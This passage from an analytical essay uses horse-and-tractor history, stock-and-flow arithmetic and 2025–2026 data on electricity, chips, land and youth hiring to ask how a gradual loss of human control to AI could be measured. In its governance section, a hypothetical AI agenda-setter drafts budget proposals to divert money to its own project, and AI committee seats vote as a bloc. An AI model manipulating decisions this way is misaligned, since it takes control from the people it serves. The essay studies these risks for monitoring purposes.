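The history of the horse therefore supports only part of the case for a slow loss to AI. It fits the argument by Kulveit and colleagues that institutions may stop looking after people they no longer need. But engines made horse feed cheaper, so the history does not support the claim that AI agents will make land and energy too expensive for people. AI could be worse for people in this respect than engines were for horses, because data centres use electricity that people also need.

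### What horses could not do

The most important difference between horses and people is that owners controlled horses' breeding. In 1920 only 1.5% of American farms had a stallion, and the country had 129,000 stallions and over 8 million geldings. The horse population fell because owners stopped breeding replacements. People decide for themselves whether to have children, so a fall in demand for workers would not reduce the human population in the same direct way.

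The comparison works better for a trade. Employers do control how many trainees they hire, and a trade that takes on too few can look healthy for years while its experienced members are still working.

Horses also could not own land, vote or organise. The Horse Association of America lobbied on their behalf and blamed tractors for farm bankruptcies in the early 1920s. But horses had no say in what it did, and farmers still decided whether to buy tractors. People can still use property and votes to claim a share of what machines produce, even if nobody wants to hire them.

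Tractors also replaced people. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 tractors had reduced the need for farm labour by the equivalent of at least 1.7 million workers, about a quarter of those still employed on farms. Without tractors, there would have been at least 956,000 more farms. Most horses were left without any use, but people who left farming could look for other jobs. Csorba notes that such jobs helped speed up the merging of small farms.

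Leontief's warning has not come true so far. He repeated it in 1982, when US unemployment was above 10% and seemed to be rising from one business cycle to the next. Since then unemployment has generally been far lower, and median real wages have not fallen. In 2015 Joel Mokyr and two co-authors dismissed the idea that machines could leave most people without useful work, arguing that people would always have a comparative advantage in something. Horses also had a comparative advantage, but that did not guarantee that their work was worth more than their upkeep.

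The better reply to Leontief is that people are much more adaptable than horses, because they can learn new jobs and operate the machines that replace them. This has protected workers well so far, but it only works while there are jobs that machines cannot do more cheaply. Horses also moved into new work for about 150 years, from coaching routes to station carts, until engines could do nearly all of it. Their long record of surviving new technologies was therefore poor evidence that they would survive the next one.

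Some economists argue that AI will not replace people the way engines replaced horses, because AI is far better than people at some tasks but only slightly better, or worse, at others. Early tractors also outperformed horses at some tasks but not others, and manufacturers fixed the tractors' weaknesses one at a time. Those weaknesses kept horses at work for a few more decades, but most of the horses' jobs still disappeared. AI may or may not improve as broadly, and we can't tell which from the history of the tractor.

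The number of horses eventually recovered somewhat. A 1999 survey counted 5.3 million in the United States, and their owners kept almost all of them for recreation.

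## Which measures of human prospects would fall late, and which early

Foals became scarce on American farms years before working horses did, because the horses already at work took years to die or leave. The same delay applies to a human workforce. Suppose an occupation employs 100,000 people, with equal numbers at every stage of a 40-year career. Each year 2,500 people retire and employers hire 2,500 replacements. If employers then halve their hiring, employment falls by only 1,250 people a year. After ten years 87,500 people still have jobs, and the total takes 40 years to settle at 50,000.

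Employment is a stock, an amount at one moment, and hiring is a flow that changes it over time. If hiring stays at the lower rate, 50,000 jobs are a committed loss from the start, but only 1,250 of them have gone after a year. Employment in an occupation can easily rise or fall by that much in an ordinary year, so the loss would be hard to see in the total at first. It would be easier to see in the number of people in their first five years of work, which would halve within five years.

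### How far behind a measure can fall

Conditions may also keep getting worse, in which case a slow quantity never catches up with them. Suppose that conditions can at first sustain a level of 100, that this sustainable level falls by r points a year, and that each year the actual level closes 1/τ of the gap between the two. Here τ is the response time in years. The gap grows by r a year and shrinks by gap/τ, so it settles where these are equal:

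gap = r × τ

If the sustainable level falls by 2 points a year and the response time is 10 years, the gap settles at 20 points.

The gap opens gradually. After ten years, the sustainable level is 80 and the actual level is about 93. After 30 years, they are 40 and 59, and the actual level is close to what was sustainable ten years earlier. A measure's response time therefore determines how many years it lags, and the faster the sustainable level falls, the more loss is still to come over those years.

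Both could be large with AI, because companies release better models every few months and a human generation lasts about 30 years. With a response time of 30 years and the same fall of 2 points a year, the actual level would still be about 49 when the sustainable level reached zero. But the formula assumes that people respond only to existing conditions. People also act on forecasts, so prices and career choices can change before conditions do.

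Ecologists who look for delayed extinctions have to survey at the right time. In a bird example in *Dynamics of extinction debt across five taxonomic groups*, the first extinction comes about ten years after a patch of habitat becomes isolated, so an earlier search for missing species would probably find none. A survey thousands of years later would be just as uninformative, because every extinction caused by the isolation would already have happened.

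### Growth that hides a shrinking share

Gross domestic product (GDP), the total output of an economy, can mislead even when it responds immediately, because it includes income that people do not receive. Suppose people receive 90% of GDP, and their share shrinks by 4% of its size each year while GDP grows 6% a year. After 30 years their share is 26%, but GDP is 5.7 times as large, so their income has risen by 69%. If growth then slows to 2% and the share keeps shrinking at the same rate, their income falls by about 2% a year. Most observers would probably blame the slowdown, although the share had been shrinking for 30 years.

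The table ranks measures by how soon they would probably change if AI agents were gradually taking over resources and work. The order is inferred from how each measure responds, because nobody has observed such a decline from beginning to end.

| Place | Measure | Warning sign | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late | Population | Falls | People prefer smaller families |
| Late | Life expectancy | Falls | Epidemic |
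| Late | Household consumption | Falls | Recession |
| Late | Total employment | Falls | Recession, more retired people |
| Middle | Wages | Fall behind living costs | Inflation |
| Middle | Labour share | Falls | Higher profits from oil or housing |
| Middle | Household wealth | Falls for typical households | Housing slump |
| Early | Prices of land and electricity | Rise faster than incomes | Speculation, fuel shortage |
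| Early | Ownership of fixed resources | Moves to companies that AI runs | People still control the companies |
| Early | Entry-level hiring | Falls | Recession, high interest rates |
| Early | Training | Fewer places or applicants | Fewer young people |
| Early | Binding decisions | Fewer require a person's agreement | Useful delegation |

### What would fall last

Population responds most slowly. If people live to 80 and births match deaths, 1.25% of the population dies each year. Halving the number of births would therefore reduce the population by only about 0.6% a year at first. Birth rates in many countries fell below replacement level before AI agents existed, so even a clear decline in population would not show that AI caused it.

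Life expectancy can fall quickly, as it did during the Covid-19 pandemic, because statisticians calculate it from the current year's death rates. In a slow economic decline, though, it would probably fall late, because people give up almost everything else before food, heating and medicine.

Household consumption can hold up for years after earnings fall. Suppose a couple earns $60,000 a year after tax and spends $50,000, and then their earnings drop to $36,000. With $56,000 in savings, they can keep spending the same amount for four years. Then they have to cut their spending by 28% all at once. A state benefit of $7,000 a year would make the savings last eight years. Pensions delay the effect even longer, since retired people live on contributions from earlier decades and on investments that may gain value when companies replace workers.

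The source of the couple's spending changes much sooner than the amount. In the first year, the share covered by their earnings falls from 100% to 72%. The national share of household consumption that comes from current earnings would therefore give more warning than consumption itself. It would also show how much people relied on savings that can run out and benefits that a government can cut.

Total employment would fall late because it is a stock and because it combines occupations that AI affects with others that it does not. If the shrinking occupation in the first example provided a tenth of all jobs, total employment would fall by an eighth of one per cent a year. The fall would be even smaller if some of the people who would have entered that occupation found other work, whether or not that work paid as well.

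All these measures might also stay high indefinitely. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out, people could remain numerous and prosperous while permanently losing influence over the direction of civilisation. A government that waited for population or consumption to fall would get no warning that people could no longer correct a bad decision.

### Pay, the labour share and wealth

Wages usually respond later than hiring does because employers rarely cut the pay of current employees and find it easier to leave vacancies empty. The Bank of Korea makes this argument about AI, according to *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026), which describes how rigid wages concentrate the losses on new entrants.

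Average pay can even rise as a result. Suppose a firm has 80 senior staff on $100,000 and 20 juniors on $50,000, so average pay is $90,000. If it halves the number of juniors, the average rises to about $94,400, although nobody has had a raise. Starting pay avoids this problem and should move earlier than the average.

The labour share can fall while wages hold up, as in Restrepo's model, so it can serve as a warning before pay falls. It would still not be among the earliest measures to fall, because AI must first produce enough to affect the national total. It also excludes income from property. In Korinek's model, people who kept all the land lived well on rent while wages almost disappeared.

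Household wealth might rise before it falls. If developers bid up the price of land for data centres, landowners there become richer on paper, while tenants pay higher rents. The national average could rise even as a typical household became worse off. Wealth falls later, when households sell assets to maintain their spending. The couple in the example would use up their savings over four years before their consumption fell.

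### What would move first

The price of land depends on the rent that buyers expect, so it can change long before the rent does. If a field earns $1,000 a year and buyers want a 5% return, they will pay $20,000 for it. If they come to expect the rent to double in ten years, they will pay about $32,300 today. This 61% increase reflects only a belief, so it may be a sign of growing competition for land or of a speculative bubble. Electricity bills depend less on such expectations, because most people use power as they buy it.

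Ownership can change even earlier than income. In the land sale example, the land register recorded the transfer on the first day, but people's income did not fall for 20 years. However, a register of owners does not record who makes an owner's decisions. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP, the proportion of corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. Unsupervised spending would probably rise first, since AI's share of GDP becomes large only after AI produces a great deal.

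Entry-level hiring falls early because a firm can reduce it without dismissing anyone. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes a study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger in which junior employment fell relative to senior employment at firms that adopted AI, mainly because those firms hired fewer juniors. *Frozen job ladder*, an analysis by the Canadian bank RBC, found that the standard figures on job losses, unemployment claims and departures from jobs did not show the weaker entry of young Americans into AI-exposed occupations.

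Even hiring figures can mislead, because total hiring can rise while fewer new staff stay. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) separates people still on the payroll at the end of a quarter from those who start and leave within it. For example, a firm might hire 100 people who all stay, and a year later hire 110, of whom 50 leave within weeks. Total hiring has risen by 10%, but the number of new staff who remain has fallen by 40%.

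Training can get worse even if the number of entry-level jobs stays the same. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which novices learn by working beside experts. Suppose an excellent engineer, with a skill level of 10, employs four novices. Software takes over half their tasks, so she keeps two. The other two go to an engineer with a skill level of 5, who could not previously afford to hire anyone. The same number of novices have jobs, and output rises because both engineers are now productive. But novices in this model become as skilled as their mentors, so the average skill of the next generation is 7.5 instead of 10.

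The novices would gain from staying with the better engineer, but they cannot pay her for it because their wages cannot fall below zero and lenders will not accept future skills as security. In Ide's model, entry-level automation can therefore raise output immediately but reduce later growth.

The opposite can also happen if software saves the best experts enough time to take on more projects and train more novices in total. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the pessimistic case better, though there is little direct evidence on where the displaced novices go. A useful early measure would record how many young people have jobs and which firms and mentors they learn from.

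### Who can make a binding decision

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), published by the US policy research institute RAND, presents a method for tracking decisions. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups decide. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle the outcome whenever they agree, and minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. The paper proposes measuring how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

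In a five-person town planning committee that decides by majority, any three members can settle a decision. This gives ten minimal coalitions, or 16 decisive coalitions including the larger groups.

Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways people could lose control. One is human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people take part. If the town cuts the committee to three members, two votes are enough, and only three minimal coalitions remain, none of which includes the two former members.

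Another is AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems gain decision-making power themselves. If they take over seats on the five-member committee, the minimal coalitions change as follows:

| Seats that AI systems hold | Only people | People and AI | Only AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

The number and size of the coalitions stay the same in every row, so only the third metric shows the change. It drops sharply with the first AI seat, from ten coalitions that can decide without AI to four, even though people still hold 80% of the seats.

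This count may still understate the loss, because it treats every seat as independent. If the AI systems in two seats are copies of one model and always agree, they need only one person's support to win, and all three people must vote together to defeat them.

The remaining route is agenda control, in which an AI system chooses the options that people vote on. Suppose three officials share a budget of 90 units equally, and an AI system drafts the proposals and uses them to move money to its own project. It first proposes 40 units each for Ann and Ben, none for Cara and 10 for the project. Ann and Ben gain, so the proposal passes. It then proposes none for Ann, 41 for Ben, 1 for Cara and 48 for the project, and Ben and Cara vote for it. Finally, it proposes 1 for Ann, none for Ben, 2 for Cara and 87 for the project, and Ann and Cara each gain a unit.

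The officials in this example consider only one vote at a time, but more foresight would not necessarily protect them. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) analyses an odd number of voters who know each other's preferences, and an agenda setter who has no vote but can choose each proposal after seeing the last result. If the voters' preferences meet a condition that holds in many problems of dividing money, the setter gets its favourite outcome whatever the starting point.

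People cast every vote in the budget example, so a count of voting coalitions would show no change. An analyst would have to include whoever sets the agenda. The danger is much smaller if the officials can add their own proposals, so it would also be useful to record how often a person proposed the winning option.

Moon and Boudreaux identify an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Three AI seats that always voted together would come close to this on the committee. A human dictator would too, so it matters who is in the coalition as well as whether one exists. Moon and Boudreaux treat the end state as irreversible, but that does not follow from the mathematics alone. A town council could still abolish the committee if it had kept the power and skills to do so.

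They recommend tracking coalitions over time and considering a minimum level of human participation in areas such as government, military operations and critical infrastructure. An organisation could meet that minimum by paying people to approve whatever an AI system suggested. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that a person's presence does not guarantee reliable oversight, and that long use of AI weakens the skills an overseer needs. A committee could therefore keep all its human members while they became less able to disagree with the AI.

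Boudreaux's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (RAND, 2026) suggests watching trends such as how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and whether a system's authority covers one task or many. A low override rate is ambiguous, because people may have checked the advice carefully or not at all before accepting it.

One way to investigate this is with a randomised trial. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts to study a dataset with an AI coding agent and recommend a policy. For each of four choices about the analysis, a coin flip determined which of two reasonable options the agent would favour, without the analysts' knowledge. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The result would be the same if they had followed the agent on 72% of choices and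 ignored it on the rest.

The coin flip for the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 percentage points, which may have been due to chance. But in an exploratory analysis, the agent's random preferences on the four earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations. More than half of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent.

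Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) notes that people usually think experts who use AI agents keep the important decisions for themselves. A record of who signed each recommendation would have supported that belief. The analysts did not necessarily do anything wrong, since both options were defensible and someone with no strong preference loses little by taking advice. The effect would be more serious if one model advised thousands of analysts and pushed all their decisions in the same direction.

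### When using AI gives people more control

*Tracking AI Influence* is a public dashboard for this kind of change. It collects indicators and news about AI's influence on the economy, culture and society, because its creators share the concern that Kulveit and colleagues raised. Measures of AI's role are easier to collect than measures of people's control, but AI's role can grow without reducing people's control.

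This is the main objection in *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on GreaterWrong. According to the post, everyone could use AI to write all their code without necessarily losing anything important, and many people would welcome the help. Boudreaux says AI has in many ways increased his own agency, because he can now build apps and simulations he never expected to be able to make.

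The post suggests looking for more direct signs by interviewing people about how they use AI, or testing whether they can predict what a system will do. An artist who can realise a particular idea with AI has more control than one who keeps generating pictures until something acceptable appears. Researchers could also insert deliberate mistakes into work that overseers check and count how many they catch. A commenter replied that such tests concentrate on failures that are easy to stage. An overseer may spot a real problem but say nothing for fear of legal liability, or the organisation may respond too slowly.

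Asking people how satisfied they are is less reliable. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, looking for ones that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. Severe cases of the most common kind, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, they gave those with a moderate or severe risk higher approval than average. People may therefore like some interactions that they would later regret.

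Sharma and colleagues also argue that losing a skill is not always a loss of control. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars can still get where she wants to go with satellite navigation. But their definition covers a person's beliefs and choices in a given situation, not the situation itself. Every worker in a town could have accurate beliefs and act on their own values while the town's only employer replaced them all.

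*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) measures people's power more broadly, by their ability to achieve a wide range of goals they might have. Suppose a programmer could once build 40 of 100 possible projects on her own and can now build 90 with AI, but her skills have faded so much that she could build only 20 without it. Her power has more than doubled if she keeps her access to AI, and halved if she loses it. To know whether she is better off, one has to test her with and without AI and find out who can withdraw it or raise its price. The metric leaves out people's ability to affect what others can achieve, which is much of what makes someone politically powerful.

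### The cost of an early warning

Measures that respond quickly to AI also respond quickly to other economic shocks. Meng and Chen compared employment in industries whose tasks AI could speed up with employment in other industries, for workers aged 22 to 24 and 35 to 44. By late 2025, employment in the exposed industries relative to the others had fallen by about 16% for the younger workers compared with the older ones. But the same calculation gives a fall of about 15% around the 2001 recession and 18% in 2008–09, before generative AI existed.

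Youth employment is especially sensitive to any pause in hiring, because people soon leave the age group. In the occupation with 40-year careers, a complete one-year hiring freeze would reduce total employment by 2.5%. If everyone started at 22, the freeze would reduce the number of workers aged 22 to 25 by a quarter, whether or not AI caused it.

False alarms can easily outnumber real ones. Suppose that analysts monitor 100 occupations, ten of which AI has put into lasting decline, and a recession begins. Hiring drops sharply in nine of the ten, but also in 27 of the other 90, so only a quarter of the 36 alarms are correct. Waiting until employment had fallen by 20% would probably rule out most of the temporary slumps, but a fall that large would take 16 years if hiring had halved.

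A shorter wait might not be enough, because in Meng and Chen's comparison the gap from the 2008–09 recession was still visible in early 2011. After too many false alarms, people can also learn to ignore a real one. Experts on American horses, for example, mistook a permanent fall in breeding for another turn of the price cycle.

Combining measures with different weaknesses would help more. A recession usually reduces demand for workers, land and electricity, so if hiring fell while land and electricity became more expensive, an ordinary recession would be a less likely explanation. A war that interrupted fuel supplies could produce much the same pattern, so analysts would also need to find out who was buying the land and electricity.

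## What figures from 2025 and 2026 show about energy, chips, jobs and income

By late 2026, employers in the United States and France were hiring fewer young people for work that AI can do, and data centres were buying so much memory that phones and computers had become more expensive. But each change has other possible causes, and some are much smaller than they first appear.

### Electricity

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA)'s *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Their use rose 17% from 2024, and use by those built for AI rose 50%. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust* puts world electricity use in 2025 at 28,600 TWh, 3% more than the year before. Data centres' share was therefore about 1.7%, although the IEA elsewhere gives 1.5%.

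In April 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that data centres would use 950 TWh of electricity in 2030. Its November projection was 1,000 TWh (*IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, Asianet Newsable, 2026). Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports that the agency expects the world to use 33,600 TWh by then, so data centres would use about 3% of the total under either projection. They would account for roughly a tenth of the growth in demand, and factories, cooling, electric vehicles and other uses would account for the rest.

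The April projection implies that data centres' electricity use will grow by about 14% a year. If that rate continued while total electricity use grew by 3.6% a year, data centres' share of the total, which is now small, would reach 10% in about 2043 and half in about 2059. Everyone else would then have a much smaller share but would still be using about 70% more electricity than today, provided that total supply did grow by 3.6% a year.

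Electricity supply is currently growing quickly. The IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* forecasts that renewable output will rise by about 1,000 TWh a year, so six months of that growth would cover all the demand data centres are expected to add in five years. Connecting new supply is harder. More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects, including some data centres, are waiting for a grid connection, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*, which estimates that better use of existing grids and more flexible rules could allow up to 1,600 gigawatts to connect fairly soon.

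Household bills depend more on local grids than on world totals. The IEA expects nearly half of the extra electricity that the United States will need by 2030 to go to data centres, but it argues that this need not raise prices. Where a grid has spare capacity, a large, steady customer can lower them by helping to pay for existing power stations and lines.

Suppose a local grid costs $100 million a year to run and households use 1 TWh, so they pay 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data centre then opens and uses another 1 TWh. If the grid has spare capacity and the only extra cost is $40 million of fuel, everyone pays 7 cents. If the utility also has to build new lines and power stations, and total costs rise to $250 million, everyone pays 12.5 cents unless regulators charge the extra cost to the data centre.

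Households fare worst if the data centre closes early. The utility saves the $40 million in fuel but still owes money for what it built, so households pay 21 cents. That would be a committed loss in the strict sense, since the debt remains after the demand that caused it is gone. The IEA warns of this kind of mismatch, because companies build data centres faster than utilities can build power stations, and often ask for larger grid connections than they need at first.

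Fuel prices make it hard to tell from actual bills how much of this has happened. The war in the Middle East disrupted shipments of liquefied gas through the Strait of Hormuz and raised the cost of generating electricity in many regions. A household's bill may have risen in 2026 because of gas prices, data centres or both. Comparing similar grids with and without many new data centres would help separate the two effects.

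### Memory chips

People have felt competition from AI most directly in the price of memory. Phones, computers and AI servers all need two main kinds of memory, DRAM for the data they are working on and NAND for storage. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026) describes a December forecast by the market research company IDC. Long-term supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take up about half of the available memory production capacity.

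The table shows how IDC expects this to affect consumers. The 2026 and 2027 figures are forecasts, and two of the 2025 figures are calculated from IDC's percentage changes.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones shipped (millions) | 1,270 | 1,090 | 953 |
| Phones under $200 (millions) | 533 | 285 | 180 |
| Average phone price | $455 | $586 | $682 |
| Computers shipped (millions) | 296 | 255 | 227 |

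Part of this has already happened. In the first three quarters of 2026, the average PC price rose about 20% and shipments fell 7%, according to 凤凰网's *等等党死心了！内存危机引爆PC大涨价* (2026), a Chinese report on the same forecast.

The rise in the average phone price overstates how much more individual phones cost, because the average also rises when cheap phones leave the market. Suppose phones under $200 cost $150 on average. If most of them left the market as IDC expects and no other phone became more expensive, the average price would still rise from $455 to about $577. That rise is slightly more than half of the forecast increase. People who would have bought the cheap phones are worse off either way. IDC expects shipments of Android phones to fall by 15.8% in 2027 and those of Apple's more expensive phones by only 2.8%. The industry's revenue would still rise by 1.9%, so someone who looked only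 at revenue would miss the decline.

IDC's analysts give two explanations for the memory shortage. One analysis, which EMSNow's *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* reprints, calls the contest for chip capacity "a zero-sum game", because a silicon wafer that goes into memory for an AI processor cannot go into a phone. IDC's *Why the memory market is still tight* (2026) also blames the manufacturers. After losing money in earlier slumps, they are deliberately limiting production and letting prices rise. On that account, AI companies created the demand, but a few chip makers are choosing to prolong the shortage. Restrictions on technology for Chinese producers limit supply further.

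Memory chips have been through many cycles in which high prices led to new factories and then to low prices. IDC thinks this time is different because demand from AI keeps growing instead of rising and falling with the seasons. The history of memory prices is not enough to refute IDC, because experts on American horses also relied on past cycles and were wrong.

IDC's forecasts have shifted as they would if the change were lasting. In February 2026, IDC's Popal and Jeronimo (2026) expected memory prices to stabilise by mid-2027, about 16 months later. By December, the company expected no relief until the second half of 2028, at least 19 months away, so the expected wait had grown over those ten months. Hunt (2026), in *Think PC prices are bad now?*, reports that analysts would not expect PC sales to rebound even if demand from AI cooled.

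TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026) notes that IDC's December forecast includes a slight rebound in shipments in 2028. Manufacturers can build more factories, so the supply of memory is fixed only for a few years. For now, this is best described as a long shortage, though one effect may be permanent. Popal and Jeronimo think that phones under $100, a market of 171 million devices, have become "permanently uneconomical".

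### Land

Data centres take up little land compared with farming. They use 485 TWh of electricity a year, an average of about 55 gigawatts. Assuming each gigawatt needs 1,000 acres for buildings, roads and substations, they occupy about 55,000 acres worldwide. Generating the electricity could take far more land. If solar panels supplied all of it, and an acre of panels produced 0.3 gigawatt-hours a year, they would cover about 1.6 million acres. By comparison, American farmers once used 93 million acres to feed their horses and mules.

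Competition for land is therefore mostly local. To open a data centre soon, a company needs a large site near a strong grid connection, and few such sites exist. Asianet Newsable reports that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the grids there can support, so companies will not build all of them. Some American developers plan to avoid waiting for a grid connection by burning gas on site. Using satellite images, the IEA found that about a fifth of these projects had begun clearing land or building.

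The agency also reports that communities increasingly oppose data centres because of electricity prices and damage to the environment. Jedlička says accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out this kind of resistance. It shows that some people object before they suffer a large loss, but not how often they win. If one town refuses a project, the project may just move to another town that needs the tax revenue more.

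### Young people looking for work

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from American payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from ADP, a payroll provider, to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month. It sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a large language model could do or help with.

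Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of people aged 22 to 25 working in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11%. In the three least exposed groups, it rose by about 10%. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the least exposed ones, compared with 15% lower a year earlier. Workers over 30 showed no comparable gap.

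Employers did this mainly by hiring fewer people. Young workers in exposed occupations became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and basic pay hardly changed. The effect on total employment was small, because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample. Across all ages, employment grew by about 4% in the most exposed group and 6% in the sample as a whole.

Some results from Brynjolfsson and his co-authors suggest that AI caused the gap, though they do not claim to have shown this. The gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it remained when they left out technology firms. They also sorted occupations using records of how people use Claude. Young people's employment fell in occupations where AI mostly does the work, but not consistently in those where it mostly helps a person do it.

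Other results weaken the case. Exposed and less exposed occupations were already on different paths before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data. Young people's employment growth differed by about 18 percentage points between the most and least exposed groups, but by only 9 once Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation. In another sample of firms, the same adjustment cut the difference from 19 points to 6, and the remaining difference could easily be due to chance.

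Graduates may have had a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI, and occupations exposed to AI happen to employ many of them. Alternatively, AI may be best at the kind of written, standardised knowledge that colleges teach, in which case allowing for education removes part of AI's effect from the estimate. Iscenko and Millet (2026), responding to an earlier version of the paper, reject AI as the most plausible explanation.

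If AI had made it much harder for recent graduates to find work, their unemployment rate should also have risen. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used US survey data from June to August 2026 and found no significant rise compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but were not looking for one raised the rate by nearly two percentage points but did not change the conclusion. Both studies could be right if graduates who fail to enter occupations exposed to AI take other jobs. Those jobs may pay less or teach them less, which would not show up in the unemployment rate.

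The French study *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, which France's central bank published in October 2026, found a similar fall in hiring without a fall in jobs. It reports that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the shortfall at about 75,000 permanent contracts a year among people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts also ended, and firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from others in their total number of employees.

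That combination need not lead to further loss. Suppose a firm with 1,000 employees used to hire 100 people a year and lose 100. If it now hires 80 and loses 80, newcomers have a fifth fewer openings, but the firm stays the same size indefinitely. In the earlier example of an occupation with 40-year careers, employment kept shrinking because the same number of people retired each year, however few the firms hired. The balance in France may not last, because employees who put off changing jobs will still retire eventually. The Banque de France's *L'IA s'installe dans les entreprises françaises* reports that French firms expect AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years.

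The link with AI is even weaker in Canada. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, 2026). Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a more general cause, such as a weak economy.

The American figures allow a rough estimate of the job losses that would be committed if AI were the cause. If employers kept hiring at the present rate and never hired the missing young people later, the gap would move up through the age groups as older workers retired, and exposed occupations would eventually be about 19% smaller than if they had kept pace. But if employers hired the same people at 27 instead of 23, total employment would hardly change.

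People who were 22 to 26 when ChatGPT came out are now in their late twenties, so researchers can start to check how they have fared since. Among workers aged 26 to 30, employment growth in the most exposed group was 5 points lower than in the least exposed group in one sample and 7 points lower in the other. Only the 7-point difference is statistically significant. So far, the gap among people in their late twenties is much smaller than the gap among those who have just started work. Some of the people who missed out on entry-level jobs may have been hired later, or employers may have cut entry-level hiring too recently for most of the effect to have reached this age group.

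### Pay as a share of income

American employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income, which is everything that people, companies and governments earn from production in the country, in the third quarter of 2026. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees' share is below half.

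This percentage can fall for reasons that have little to do with AI replacing workers. Suppose total income is 100 units:

- Employees receive 50 units in pay and benefits.
- Self-employed people earn 8.
- Profits, rent and interest come to 18.
- Taxes on production and imports take 7.
- The remaining 17 cover depreciation, the wear on buildings and machines.

If companies then buy more computer chips, which become obsolete faster than buildings, depreciation might rise to 19 units and total income to 102. Employees' share would fall from 50% to 49% even though nobody's pay or profit had changed. Their share would also fall if tariffs rose, if energy companies' profits jumped, or if some employees became freelancers and earned the same as before.

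Economists therefore use several measures of the labour share. One leaves out depreciation and gives 60% in this example both before and after the companies buy more chips. Another counts part of self-employed people's income as pay. Counting three-quarters of it raises the share from 50% to 56%. A fall in all of the measures would be stronger evidence than a fall in one that workers were getting a smaller share of income, but it would not show that AI was the cause.

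Pay can keep rising while its share falls, so the US figure is at most a sign of relative loss. The threshold of one half has no economic significance.

### Who holds the resources now

People own nearly everything in these figures, mostly through companies. Five large technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects them to invest 75% more in 2026. Their investment already exceeds global investment in oil and gas production. AI agents decide how to use some of the computing power, and a few can spend cryptocurrency, but the data centres, chips and land belong to shareholders and lenders.

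So far, this is therefore mainly a conflict among people over distribution. Phone buyers are paying more, to the benefit of memory manufacturers, and some young people are missing out on office jobs while their would-be employers save the wages. The IEA notes that data centres now cost too much for companies to finance from their own funds, so growth depends on what lenders and shareholders expect to earn. Investors could therefore slow construction without any new law.

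None of these figures measures how much AI agents control. Unsupervised spending by AI agents, which Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking, would be a better measure.

### Committed loss, shortage or ordinary change

Whether the loss is lasting depends on the baseline, as it does with the climate. If companies stopped building data centres tomorrow and only kept the existing ones running, electricity supply would soon outgrow their demand, and manufacturers could return much of their capacity to memory for phones within a few years. Most of the pressure on resources would then be temporary. If data centres instead keep growing at 14% a year, there may be a lasting loss, but that growth is an assumption about what investors and governments will decide.

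Jobs are different because firms can automate more work with existing data centres. The fall in entry-level hiring in the United States is the best candidate for a committed loss in these figures, but its cause is also the most disputed, and similar gaps opened around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09. On present evidence, electricity use looks like ordinary growth with some local strain, memory is in a long shortage, and the changes in hiring and income could be temporary or lasting.

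Several observations would count against a committed loss, and most of them should be possible within about three years:

| Resource | Would count against a committed loss | Would count in favour |
|---|---|---|
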